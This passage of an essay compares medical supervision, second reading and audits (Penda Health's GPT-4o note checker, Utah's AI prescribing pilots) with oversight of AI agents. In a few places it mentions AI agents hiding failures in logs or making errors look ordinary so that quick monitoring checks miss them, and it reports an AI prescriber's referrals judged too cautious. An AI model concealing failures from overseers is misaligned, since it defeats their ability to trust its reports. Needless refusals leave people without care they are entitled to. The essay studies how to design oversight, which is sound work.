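The direction of the changes may be more informative than their number. If the presentations had been wrong at random, the supervisors would have found about as many patients healthier than described as sicker. On average they found them sicker, which suggests that the presentations were too reassuring. The trainees needn't have been hiding anything, because a trainee who overlooks a worrying sign can't mention it. A supervisor who knew about this bias could assume that every patient was a little sicker than described, but that wouldn't reveal which patients the trainee had misjudged. Being more suspicious had the same limitation in the CUDA example, where the log looked the same whether the agent had stopped sensibly or hidden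 a failure.

Accounts can also overstate a problem. *Clinical supervision of the initial interview* compared the charts of 78 psychiatric outpatients whose first interview was directly supervised with those of 78 whose trainee had traditional supervision. The directly supervised patients received less severe diagnoses. Among patients from the early intake period, more than twice as many of those directly supervised were still in treatment four months later or had successfully finished a short course. The two groups were different patients, so the comparison is weaker than one that judges each case twice.

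Larger studies mostly favour direct supervision too, but none isolates the effect of information as well. Kilminster and Jolly describe one that covered all 3,667 patients who came to five Harvard teaching hospitals over seven months with one of six complaints, such as chest pain or a head injury. Direct supervision was associated with better care regardless of the trainee's seniority or the urgency of the case. But the researchers did not assign patients to supervision at random, and the hospitals may have differed in how well they supervised. The researchers also judged from the records whether trainees had followed guidelines, and a trainee with a supervisor in the room may write fuller notes as well as give better care. *The effect of clinical supervision on patient and residency education outcomes* (2013), a summary of a systematic review, reports that closer supervision was associated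 with better outcomes, but advises caution because the studies were of limited quality.

### When closer supervision did not clearly reduce errors

A randomised trial seems to contradict this. Finn, Metlay and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety*, had 22 senior doctors at a large teaching hospital supervise trainees in two ways, in random order. The senior doctor joined the trainees' work rounds on patients already in the hospital under closer supervision, and was available but didn't join under standard supervision. Across 1,259 patients, there were 91.1 medical errors per 1,000 patient-days with closer supervision and 107.6 with standard supervision, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.21).

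However, the supervisors in the standard arm didn't rely on the trainees' accounts alone. Finn and colleagues had them see new admissions with the trainees and meet later in the day to discuss the existing patients. According to Physician's Weekly's *Effects of increased inpatient attending physician supervision*, they also examined the existing patients independently. The trial therefore mainly tested whether having the supervisor join the trainees' rounds helps, whereas Gennis and Gennis tested whether having the supervisor see the patient at all helps. Direct examination could be very useful even if joining the rounds adds little to it.

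The two studies also measured different things. Gennis and Gennis recorded supervisors changing their minds, and Finn and colleagues counted errors. Supervisors could often change their minds without much effect on errors, particularly if most of the resulting changes in treatment were minor.

The trial also doesn't rule out a real benefit, so its finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that supervision on rounds does nothing. The error rate was 15% lower with closer supervision, and a rough calculation from the published uncertainty ranges suggests the true effect could be anywhere from about 40% fewer errors to about 10% more.

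Rounds took the same time in both arms, but when a senior doctor was present, the most junior trainees spoke for 55 minutes instead of 64, and trainees felt less autonomous. A checker who joins the discussion may therefore hear less of what the trainees know. All the senior doctors rated the quality of care highly when they had joined rounds, compared with 80% when they hadn't, although the number of errors did not clearly fall. Supervisors may overestimate how much their presence helps, which is another reason to be cautious about the 27% in the earlier study.

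*A Controlled Investigation of Optimal Internal Medicine Ward Team Structure* reports a similar null result from a hospital in Los Angeles County that gave some ward teams more senior doctors per trainee. Length of stay, readmissions and deaths did not differ. But the teams with more senior doctors treated only 184 patients, so the study could have detected only a large effect. Adding a senior doctor to a team also doesn't necessarily give anyone new information about a patient.

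Watching an AI agent work in real time is different from inspecting the files and results it worked with. The trial gives some reason to doubt that live observation adds much for an overseer who already inspects the evidence independently, but it gives no reason to rely on the agent's summary.

### When the operator chooses what to record

Many medical records give a checker more than the specialist's verbal account but less than examining the patient would, because the specialist decides what to record. Breast ultrasound and colonoscopy are two examples. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel, then withdraws it slowly while looking for polyps, growths that can become cancerous. The doctor usually photographs certain landmarks and any polyps found. A photograph of the far end of the bowel shows that the camera got there, but not how carefully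 the doctor looked on the way back. A polyp the doctor missed would appear in a photograph only by accident.

A reviewer could work from the saved photographs, a full video or a repeat examination. Suppose, for illustration, that doctors missed 20 polyps in a group of examinations. Two are visible in the background of saved photographs, ten crossed the screen unnoticed, and eight were hidden behind folds of the bowel and never appeared on camera. Suppose also that the reviewer spots 60% of the polyps that the evidence shows.

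| Evidence | Missed polyps it could show | Polyps the reviewer finds |
|---|---|---|
| Saved photographs | 2 | 1.2 |
| Full video | 12 | 7.2 |
| Repeat examination | 20 | 12 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in all three rows. The last row is optimistic, because a second doctor may also fail to look behind some folds. Video is much better than photographs at exposing carelessness, but the first doctor still chose where to point the camera. A complete log of an AI agent's actions has the same weakness. An overseer can see from it that the agent misread a file, but it won't include the contents of a file that the agent should have opened and didn't. To find that kind of error, the overseer has to be able to search the files independently.

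Pathology has a similar limit. A pathologist who receives an organ from a surgeon cuts small pieces from it, sets them in wax and puts very thin slices on glass slides. A second pathologist usually gets only those slides. They may recognise a cancer that the first pathologist misclassified, but they can't find one in tissue that never reached a slide. High agreement between pathologists who read the same slides therefore doesn't show that the first one sampled the right tissue. If the laboratory has kept the rest of the organ, the second pathologist can ask for more samples. If a needle biopsy missed the lump, someone has to take more tissue from the patient.

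A good test of how much extra evidence matters would follow the design of Gennis and Gennis and give the same reviewers the same cases with increasing amounts of evidence. This would be better than comparing a hospital that reviews photographs with one that reviews video, because the hospitals would also differ in their patients and doctors. The test would also need a repeat examination or long follow-up to show whether a changed verdict was an improvement.

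Sometimes the account adds to the evidence, as when a radiologist reads a scan along with the referring doctor's note. The note may contain facts that the image lacks, such as where the pain is, that help the radiologist look in the right place. But it also conveys the referring doctor's suspicion, which may sway the radiologist much as seeing a first reader's recall decision seems to have swayed the English second readers. If the radiologist records an opinion on the scan alone before reading the note, anyone who later checks the decision can see what the note changed.

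A specialist who gives a second opinion from another city, using only the patient's records, is in much the same position as the consultant on the telephone. If the specialist disagrees with the local doctor, the local doctor may have made a mistake or may have seen something that never went into the records. A count of changed diagnoses includes both cases, so it is a poor measure of errors caught unless someone finds out what was wrong with the patients.

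### A language model that reads the clinician's notes

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested a checker that depends almost entirely on the clinician's account. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship, see most of its patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool, AI Consult, which checks clinicians' notes as they write them. When a clinician finishes typing in a field such as the history or the diagnosis, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which returns green for no concerns, yellow for moderate ones or red for serious ones. A red alert pops up on the screen, and the clinician has to acknowledge it but can then leave the decision unchanged.

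From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study covers 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 doctors, who didn't know about the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. OpenAI funded the study, and several of the researchers work for OpenAI or Penda. The table gives results for the main period, which began in March. The last two columns are calculated from the published reductions.

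| Type of error | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) | Visits with an error, without the tool | Visits with an error, with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% (22% to 41%) | 28% | 19% |
| Choice of tests | 10% (1% to 19%) | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7% to 24%) | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% (7% to 18%) | 57% | 49% |

A second mammogram reader catches a quarter to a third of missed cancers, and the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors are smaller than that. The comparison is loose because the error reductions are net figures and "error" covers everything from a wrong diagnosis to missing advice for the patient.

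The more important limitation is that the doctors who counted the errors also had only the notes. If a clinician failed to feel a lump and wrote nothing about it, neither the model nor the panel could detect the error. The study therefore counted only errors that left a trace, so it measured spotting and upholding with $t$ set to 1 in the formula $c = t \times s \times u$. If half of all diagnostic errors leave no trace in the notes, and the tool has no effect on those, the true reduction in diagnostic errors is about 8% instead of 16%.

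The panel's ratings were also noisy. When two doctors rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than expected by chance, with kappas between 0.22 and 0.29. Such noise would usually make a real improvement look smaller, so it isn't a reason to dismiss the result.

A more serious worry is that some of the improvement may be in the notes instead of the care. History-taking errors fell the most, and by the end of the study the typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A rater can't always tell whether a clinician asked the patient more questions or just wrote down more of the answers. When Korom and colleagues had language models do the rating instead, GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the doctors' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest that Goodhart's law, which says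 that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it, may explain the difference. Clinicians who had spent weeks trying to meet one language model's standards may have learned to write notes that another would rate highly.

A checker that can't see the patient can still prompt someone who can to gather more information. Penda designed the tool to give a red alert when vital signs such as temperature or pulse were missing, and the natural response is to measure them. Such a prompt can add evidence to the record, unlike rereading a finished note. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, heard a sign of a heart defect through a stethoscope while examining an infant. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," Njeri said, crediting the tool, and a specialist confirmed the defect. One story can't show how often this happens, but it suggests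 that an AI overseer with a limited view should be able to request further checks as well as give a verdict.

### Spotting errors and acting on alerts

The model's colours were informative but far from reliable. When its last rating of the diagnosis was red, the panel found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits, compared with 21% when it was green. For treatment, the figures were 68% and 34%. The panel also worked from the notes, so the model could in principle have detected most of the errors in visits it had rated green.

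Clinicians also ignored many alerts at first. In the opening weeks, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, about the same as in the comparison group, where the model ran but nobody saw its alerts. Penda then sped up the software, coached clinicians and showed them how their rates compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, while the comparison group's stayed at about 40%. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could have been due to chance, and 13% in the main period.

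That is good evidence that a checker's value depends on whether people act on its warnings. It doesn't show how much the coaching contributed, because the software improved over the same months. Rewarding clinicians for clearing alerts is also risky, because they can sometimes clear them by rewording the note. But rewording after an alert doesn't easily explain why the share of visits in which the model's first verdict on any part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool and did not fall in the comparison group. Clinicians with the tool had apparently learned to avoid some problems before any alert appeared, though they may also have learned to write notes that didn't set off alerts.

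Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports about patients in the two groups, and these show failures at each step of the check:

- In six cases the model had raised an alert that might have prevented or reduced the harm. Three of these were in the comparison group, where the clinician couldn't see it. In the other three, the clinician had access to the tool but didn't see the alert or didn't act on it. Two of the six patients died.
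- In three cases the model failed to suggest a safer alternative. One of these involved a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy.
- In three cases the model could not have helped, because the clinician never entered the necessary detail or the patient left before the visit was complete.

Twelve cases are too few to estimate how common each kind of failure is. The last group is probably underrepresented, because an omission that leaves no trace is also less likely to lead to a safety report.

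### Harmful advice

A checker with limited information can also make a correct decision worse. Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues examined this in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), a review of 1,469 records from Penda's clinics between July and September 2024. At that time, clinicians had to request the model's advice. A panel of doctors found actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. In 118 visits (8.0%), a risk in the clinician's first version of the notes was fully removed in the final version.

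On these figures, the final notes contained more than one harmful recommendation for every two risks removed. Some of the 67 may not have been wrongful overrulings, because the clinician may have intended to do the same thing anyway. The count of benefits also leaves out risks that the advice only partly reduced. Even so, a study that counted only the risks removed would have made the tool look much better than it was.

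Penda's earlier audit of 100 randomly selected cases found no harmful advice in the 99 with enough documentation to assess. If the true rate had been 7.8% and the auditors had recognised every harmful recommendation, the chance of finding none would have been about 1 in 3,000. The tool or its use may have changed between the audit and the review, but more likely the two groups of reviewers had different standards for what counted as harmful. Applying the rule of three to Penda's audit would have given an upper limit of about 3%, less than half the rate the later panel found.

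### The later trial

Better notes matter mainly if patients do better. In the 2025 study by Korom and colleagues, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said about a week later that they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients. That difference could have been due to chance, and about 60% of patients didn't respond to the follow-up call. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was also a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those given inappropriate medicines were less likely to do so than those given only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

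*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, June 2026) reported a larger test of patient outcomes. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants who did not know which group each patient was in phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. Experts then decided which patients' treatment had failed, using signs such as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or having a missed diagnosis. This evidence did not depend on the clinician's notes in the way the earlier ratings had.

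Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjusting for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results probably differ in direction because the two groups had different mixes of clinics. For example, one clinic supplied 23% of patients in the tool group and 9% in the other group. The trial rules out a very large benefit but not a modest one.

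This trial was too small to have a good chance of confirming the earlier result, even if that result was right. Suppose every treatment failure came from a treatment error and the tool prevented 13% of them. The failure rate would drop from 2.0% to about 1.7%, and a trial would need roughly 85,000 patients for a good chance of detecting that. Agweyu and colleagues had planned their trial to detect a drop from 2% to 1%.

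Two other differences may have reduced the measured effect. Clinicians in the trial had no extra incentives to act on the alerts, whereas Penda had pushed hard for clinicians to do so in the earlier study. The trial also began four days after the earlier rollout ended, in mostly the same clinics, so some clinicians in the comparison group may already have learned from the tool.

The notes improved again. A panel of family doctors reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan or the completeness of the notes were about 70% higher with the tool. The headline of NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) is based on this kind of evidence. The results for specific conditions support it less. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 76% of patients with a high fever when they had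 the tool and 79% when they didn't, and the trial found no clear differences in the diagnosis or treatment of high blood pressure or of malnutrition in children. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run.

So the tool reliably improves what clinicians write and probably improves some of what they do, but its effect on patients' health is still unknown. Someone who tests an AI overseer by rating an agent's reports before and after review could easily find better reports and mistake them for better outcomes. The test should also include evidence that doesn't come from the agent, such as whether its software still works two weeks later.

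The trial's experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the clinician's choice about whether to follow the advice was justified in only 28% of cases.

That looks like a serious failure to act on a good checker's alerts, and much of it probably was. But the experts had not seen the patients either. A clinician might reject an alert out of habit or haste, or because the child in the room looked much better than the notes suggested. If the clinician didn't write the reason down, the experts can't tell which happened. The tool also sometimes objected despite a good reason in the notes. One clinician surveyed by Korom and colleagues complained that it objected to injections even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting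 up every medicine. Penda could ask clinicians to record why they reject an alert, and it could have a second clinician examine a random sample of those patients the same day. The recorded reasons would be easier to collect, but the examinations would be needed to check whether they were true.

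## Audits after the decision

Second readers and arbitrators usually act before a decision affects the patient. An audit comes later, but it may still catch a few errors in time to correct them. Its sample also gives an estimate of how many errors the unreviewed decisions contain. An audit can serve one of these purposes well and the other badly.

### Scoring a colleague's old report

American radiologists do much of their auditing during routine work. Someone reading a new scan usually opens the patient's earlier scans and reports for comparison. Under RADPEER, a programme run by the American College of Radiology, the reader can then score the earlier report. A score of 1 means agreement, 2 means an understandable miss, and 3 means a mistake that a radiologist should usually have avoided. More than 18,000 radiologists take part, according to the software directory IntuitionLabs.

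These reviewers have an advantage over most other checkers, because the new scan may show that a faint spot on the old one has grown. Even so, they report few problems. *Quantitative Approach to Quality Review of Prenatal Ultrasound Examinations* puts the usual discrepancy rate below 10% and notes that reviewers judge most discrepancies clinically unimportant. In one ultrasound study, the rate of significant discrepancies was under 1%.

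Radiologists who reread scans without seeing the original report disagree far more. Abujudeh and colleagues (2010) had three experienced radiologists at Massachusetts General Hospital each reread 60 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis, half of which they had reported themselves. The radiologists had a major disagreement with a colleague's report in 26% of cases and with their own earlier report in 32%.

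When two readings contradict each other, at least one is wrong or debatable, but it may be the second rather than the first. So if radiologists contradict themselves 32% of the time, at least 16% of their readings must be wrong or debatable, which is still well above the rate RADPEER usually finds.

Some of the gap comes from the mix of cases, because abdominal CT is harder to read than most of a radiology department's work. Geijer and Geijer (2018), in *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review*, found discrepancy rates from 0.4% to 22% across 46 articles, depending on the setting. Rates tended to be high when the second reader was a subspecialist. In *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies*, consultants who had to issue the final report on 1,250 CT scans disagreed with the trainee's provisional report in 14% of cases, and 6% were major disagreements. Trainees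 make more mistakes than consultants, but a consultant who must sign the report also has more reason to check carefully than a colleague scoring an old report.

The scoring method probably explains the rest of the gap. The reviewer sees the original conclusion, often knows who wrote it, and may work for that person. Reviewers also don't always complete their assigned reviews. In *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program*, a pilot study, radiologists reviewed 76% of the 2,241 cases chosen for them, and individual completion rates ranged from 26% to 100%. If they tended to skip long or awkward cases, the reviewed cases would make the department's work look better than it was.

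The scores are unreliable too. In *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings*, 21 subspecialists scored the same set of discrepancies. Kappa was 0.11 on the full scale, and 0.20 when the researchers counted only whether a case scored badly enough to need further review. If a department used such scores to rank its radiologists, the ranking would mostly reflect chance, although kappa can be low partly because the cases are similar.

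Many departments have therefore moved to "peer learning", in which radiologists submit instructive cases, including their own mistakes, and discuss them without scores or blame. The cases come from surgery and pathology results, conferences, complaints and later scans, which reveal most serious errors anyway. *Why radiologists should think twice about RADPEER and consider nonrandom peer review*, in Radiology Business, reports a similar argument by Jason Itri of the University of Virginia and colleagues.

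This seems a sensible trade if the aim is to learn from errors, but the department loses its estimate of how common they are, because nobody knows how many never came to light. To get that estimate, colleagues could reread a small random sample blind, and the department could keep the results separate from anyone's personal record. An organisation that audits AI agents could likewise learn from a collection of known failures and measure the failure rate on a random sample of runs.

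### Why a random tenth finds so few misses

A cervical smear is a sample of cells from the cervix, spread on a glass slide. A screener searches the slide under a microscope for the few abnormal cells that may be among many thousands of normal ones. Federal rules under a 1988 US law require laboratories to rescreen at least 10% of the slides that each screener calls negative before reporting those results. The rescreened slides must include some chosen at random and some from women with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer.

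A 1999 evidence report for the US Agency for Health Care Policy and Research attributed about two-thirds of false-negative smears to sampling, meaning that the abnormal cells never reached the slide, and about one-third to reading. Out of 300 false negatives, about 100 are therefore on slides where a screener could have seen the abnormal cells. A random tenth of the negative slides contains about 10 of those. If the second screener spots 80% of them, which is a generous assumption, the rescreen finds 8, or 8% of the reading errors and less than 3% of all the false negatives.

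These percentages don't depend on how good the laboratory is. A careless laboratory has more misses, and the rescreen finds more of them, but the share it finds stays the same.

Rescreening a random tenth of slides is better suited to measuring error rates, though it's not very good at that either. Suppose a screener passes 10,000 slides a year and 1 in 200 of them contains a missed abnormality. The rescreen covers 1,000 slides, of which 5 contain misses, and finds 4. If the screener missed twice as many, the rescreen would find 8 on average, but in about one year in ten it would find 4 or fewer. The most dangerous abnormalities are rarer still, so a laboratory could need years of rescreening to identify a screener who often missed them.

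Rescreening finds more errors when the laboratory targets high-risk women. If the riskiest tenth of women had 40% of the missed abnormalities, rescreening only their slides would find 32 of the 100 reading errors, compared with 8 for a random tenth. However, the laboratory can only target risks it knows about, so it would treat a high-risk woman like any other if her doctor left her history off the request form. The error rate in a targeted sample also can't be used as the rate for all slides.

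British laboratories instead used rapid rescreening, in which a second screener looks at every negative slide for a minute or two. Arbyn and colleagues (2003) did a meta-analysis of a variant in which the quick look comes before the full screening. The quick look found about 65% of the abnormal slides and about 86% of those with high-grade abnormalities. Rescreening would find a smaller share, because slides that a full screening has already missed are harder than average. But even if it found only 30% of them, it would catch 30 of the 100 reading errors, nearly four times as many as checking a random tenth would.

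A quick look at every negative slide need not take much more work than fully rescreening a tenth of them. US rules limit a screener to 100 slides a day, spread over at least eight hours, or about five minutes each. Fully rescreening a tenth therefore averages half a minute per negative slide, while a quick look takes one or two minutes per slide. For the same amount of work, one-minute looks find more misses as long as they spot at least 16% of the misses on the slides checked.

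These results favour briefly checking every AI agent's log over carefully reading a few, if the aim is to catch errors and some of them are conspicuous. They don't apply well to an agent that makes its errors look ordinary, whether by training or by design, because a quick look would be the first check to fail. Neither method would find the 200 abnormalities that never reached a slide.

### How well reviewers of records agree

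Whether a slide contains abnormal cells is a fairly narrow question. Reviewers of hospital records often face a much broader one, such as whether better care would have prevented a death.

In *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors*, Hayward and Hofer (2001) had 14 trained doctors review 111 deaths at seven US veterans' hospitals, with several reviewers for most cases. Reviewers rated about 6% of the deaths as probably or definitely preventable, but the reliability of their ratings was only 0.34, where 1 is perfect. When one reviewer rated a death as probably or definitely preventable, the next was about as likely to rate it definitely not preventable as to agree.

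Low reliability can greatly inflate the count of a rare event. Suppose 10 of 1,000 deaths were truly preventable, and a reviewer recognises 8 of them but also wrongly labels 5% of the other 990 as preventable. The reviewer reports about 58 preventable deaths, nearly six times the true number. Hayward and Hofer asked their reviewers for probabilities and adjusted for this unreliability and for how long the patients would probably have lived. They estimated that with the best care, only 0.5% of the patients who died would have lived another three months in good cognitive health.

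Later studies have found slightly better agreement. Hogan and colleagues (2015) reviewed 3,400 deaths in English hospitals and judged 3.6% of them avoidable, with a kappa a little under 0.5 between reviewers. The doctors who rated the notes from Penda's clinics agreed with each other less closely.

Averaging several reviewers helps. If one reviewer's rating has a reliability of $r$, the average of $k$ independent ratings has a reliability of

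$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

When $r$ is 0.3, reaching 0.8 takes about nine reviewers. Few hospitals could afford this, but an organisation that uses language models as reviewers might. However, the models' ratings would have to be independent, and language models tend to make the same mistakes. Even nine independent reviewers would agree more closely only about what the record contains.

The rule of three also assumes that auditors never report an error that isn't there. Reviewers like these would almost always report at least one error in an audit of a few hundred good decisions. If they reported none, the reason might only be that they were lenient.

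### When the reviewer knows how the case ended

Audits often begin with a bad outcome, and knowing the outcome changes how reviewers judge the decisions that led to it. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, tested this with 112 anaesthetists. They took 21 real cases in which a patient had been harmed and wrote a second version of each, keeping the care identical but making a temporary injury permanent or a permanent one temporary. Each anaesthetist saw only one version of a case and didn't know the purpose of the study.

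In 15 of the 21 pairs, reviewers judged the same care significantly more harshly when the injury was permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one reduced the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28 points.

A severe injury is some evidence that the anaesthetist did something wrong that the case summary leaves out, and a reviewer might reasonably take that into account. But the reviewers were asked whether the described care was appropriate, and a shift of about 30 points seems too large for this explanation alone, since careful anaesthetists also have patients who suffer permanent injuries.

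Researchers can reduce hindsight bias by having reviewers judge the evidence before they learn the outcome. In *Prevalence, features, and explanations of missed and misinterpreted pancreatic cancer on imaging*, reviewers first reread old scans from people who later had pancreatic cancer and from others who didn't, without knowing which were which. One reviewer then learned who had developed cancer and where the tumour was, and scored the original reports on the RADPEER scale. The blinded reading is a fairer test of what a radiologist could have noticed, and the later review helps explain why the original reader missed the cancer.

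Ireland's national cervical screening programme, CervicalCheck, shows what can happen when an audit leaves out the blinded step. When a woman who had attended screening developed cervical cancer, the programme had her earlier slides reread. Vicky Phelan's 2011 smear was reported as negative. She was diagnosed with cervical cancer in 2014, and a review that year concluded the 2011 result had been wrong, but she didn't learn of this until 2017. In April 2018 she settled a court case for €2.5 million against the American laboratory that had read the slide. It then emerged that reviewers had disagreed with the original results of more than 200 women with cancer, and that most of the women hadn't been told.

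The scandal combined two separate questions. One was whether the women should have been told, and the government's inquiry, led by the public health doctor Gabriel Scally, severely criticised the programme for not telling them. The other was whether the laboratories had been careless. Scally's report found no quality-related reason to stop using the laboratories, although much of the public took the audit results as proof of carelessness.

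A panel from Britain's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists then had the slides of more than 1,000 women with cancer reread. In 2019 it reported that the new reading differed from the original for 308 of them, about 30%, and concluded that 159 had missed a chance to prevent the cancer or find it earlier. It considered the pattern similar to that in England's programme. These are serious failures for the women, but the reviewers knew that every slide came from someone who had developed cancer. They would naturally look longer at a doubtful cell, and call it abnormal more readily, than a screener who sees almost entirely normal slides.

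We therefore can't tell from the 30% how many of the misses a competent screener would have avoided. To find out, the reviewers would have had to read the same slides mixed with many from women who stayed healthy, as the Swiss researchers did with mammograms. If they had also called 10% of the healthy women's slides abnormal, the 30% would be much weaker evidence of avoidable misses. The comparison with England is more useful than the raw figure, because hindsight should affect both countries' reviews in roughly the same way.

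A programme that audits known failures should probably decide in advance what it will tell the people affected and how it will explain a changed result. Otherwise, people will take every disagreement between reviewers as negligence and silence about it as a cover-up.

### Whether audits change what clinicians do

An audit can also improve later decisions. Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, has pooled randomised trials of "audit and feedback", in which someone measures clinicians' work against a standard and shows them the result. The latest version of Cochrane's *Audit and feedback* covers 292 studies published up to June 2020, mostly of doctors' prescribing and test-ordering.

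In the 177 studies that allowed a direct comparison with no feedback, the median improvement was 2.7 percentage points, and the middle half of the results ran from 0 to 8.6 points. An average that gave larger studies more weight was 6.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.1 to 8.2. If clinicians follow a guideline in 60 of 100 cases, a gain of 2.7 points corrects about 7% of the 40 lapses, and a gain of 6.2 points about 16%. Many of the trials combined feedback with training or reminders, so feedback alone may have a smaller effect.

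The gains were larger when clinicians had initially been doing badly. They were also larger when the feedback covered the clinician's own work instead of the team's, compared it with top performers' work, came from a respected colleague and included a plan for improvement. Repeating the feedback was associated with smaller gains, which the reviewers had not expected. These patterns come mostly from comparisons between different trials, so the evidence for them is weaker than for the overall effect.

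Feedback to an AI developer could have a much larger effect, because one change to a model changes the behaviour of every copy. But if the auditors see only the records, the feedback may improve the records instead of the decisions, which may explain some of the improvement at Penda's clinics.

### Utah's prescription-renewal pilot

Utah is running audits of this kind on AI systems that prescribe medicines. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can exempt a company from some state rules while it tests a product. In January 2026 the office let the company Doctronic begin a pilot in which an AI renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. In the first phase, a physician has to approve every renewal.

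The state published results from the first five months in May. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Per 1,000 requests, the published percentages work out as follows:

| What the AI did | What the physicians thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | First physician agreed | about 655 |
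| Recommended renewal | First physician wanted more information, second agreed with the AI | about 43 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither physician agreed | about 22 |
| Referred to a physician | Referral was appropriate | about 193 |
| Referred to a physician | Referral was too cautious | about 87 |

The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. The state also reports that either the first or the second physician agreed with 97%, but the review procedure behind this figure favors the AI. A second physician looked at a renewal only if the first had objected, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. If second physicians had also looked at the 655 renewals the first physician agreed with and objected to 5% of them, they would have added about 33 objections.

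The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the state's medical board, says the physicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That would be reassuring if two physicians had independently reviewed the same random sample of cases, but the 97% figure can't show that the two rates of agreement match.

A more serious limitation is that the physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered (TechTarget, *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*). In the 9% of cases where the first physician didn't agree with the AI, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results.

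The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that the AI can work from a national record of medicines dispensed by pharmacies, which may lack information found in a patient's full health record, such as test results, a new diagnosis of kidney disease, a pregnancy or a bad reaction to a drug. The full record may also show that a hospital doctor has stopped a medicine that still appears active in the dispensing record. If the AI renews that medicine and the reviewing physician sees only the dispensing record and the patient's answers, the physician will probably agree, and the audit will count a mistake as a success.

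The memo recommends encouraging patients to share their full records but not requiring it. It argues that the pilot already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, and that pharmacists in most states can give emergency refills based on dispensing history alone. It also argues that a strict rule would shut out many people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. These are reasonable arguments for letting the pilot continue. But the memo concedes that a pharmacist or emergency doctor learns more by meeting the patient, and that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats.

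The patients who do share their records could help measure how much physicians miss in the ordinary review. A physician could judge each of these patients' renewals first from what the AI had gathered and again after seeing the full record, as supervisors in the American teaching clinic judged cases before and after seeing the patient. The share of verdicts that changed would give a rough estimate. Patients who share their records may differ from those who don't, but the estimate would still be better than assuming that physicians miss nothing.

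Physicians considered 31% of the AI's referrals too cautious, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. Doing so poses another risk, because some of the referrals were for new laboratory work, and a physician who hasn't seen the result can't tell whether the test was unnecessary. The state has said it welcomes the caution and isn't in a hurry to reduce it.

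About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit yet. In April, the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot to be suspended. The state has since removed one drug from the list and begun an independent evaluation.

Sources differ on how many cases the planned reviews will cover, which affects what the reviews could show. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes advance review for the first 250 patients, while the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes it for the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. If 250 reviews found no errors, that would put the error rate below 1.2%. But 250 patients spread over 190 drugs would give only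 one or two cases for most drugs, far too few to judge whether the AI handles any particular one safely.

### What a clean record would show in the acne pilot

In October 2026 a second company, Nolla Health, began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI issues new prescriptions for acne creams and gels. Adults fill in a questionnaire and use a phone to scan their faces from five angles. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) and ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describe oversight that loosens in three stages, but they differ on details such as whether one or two physicians approve each early prescription.

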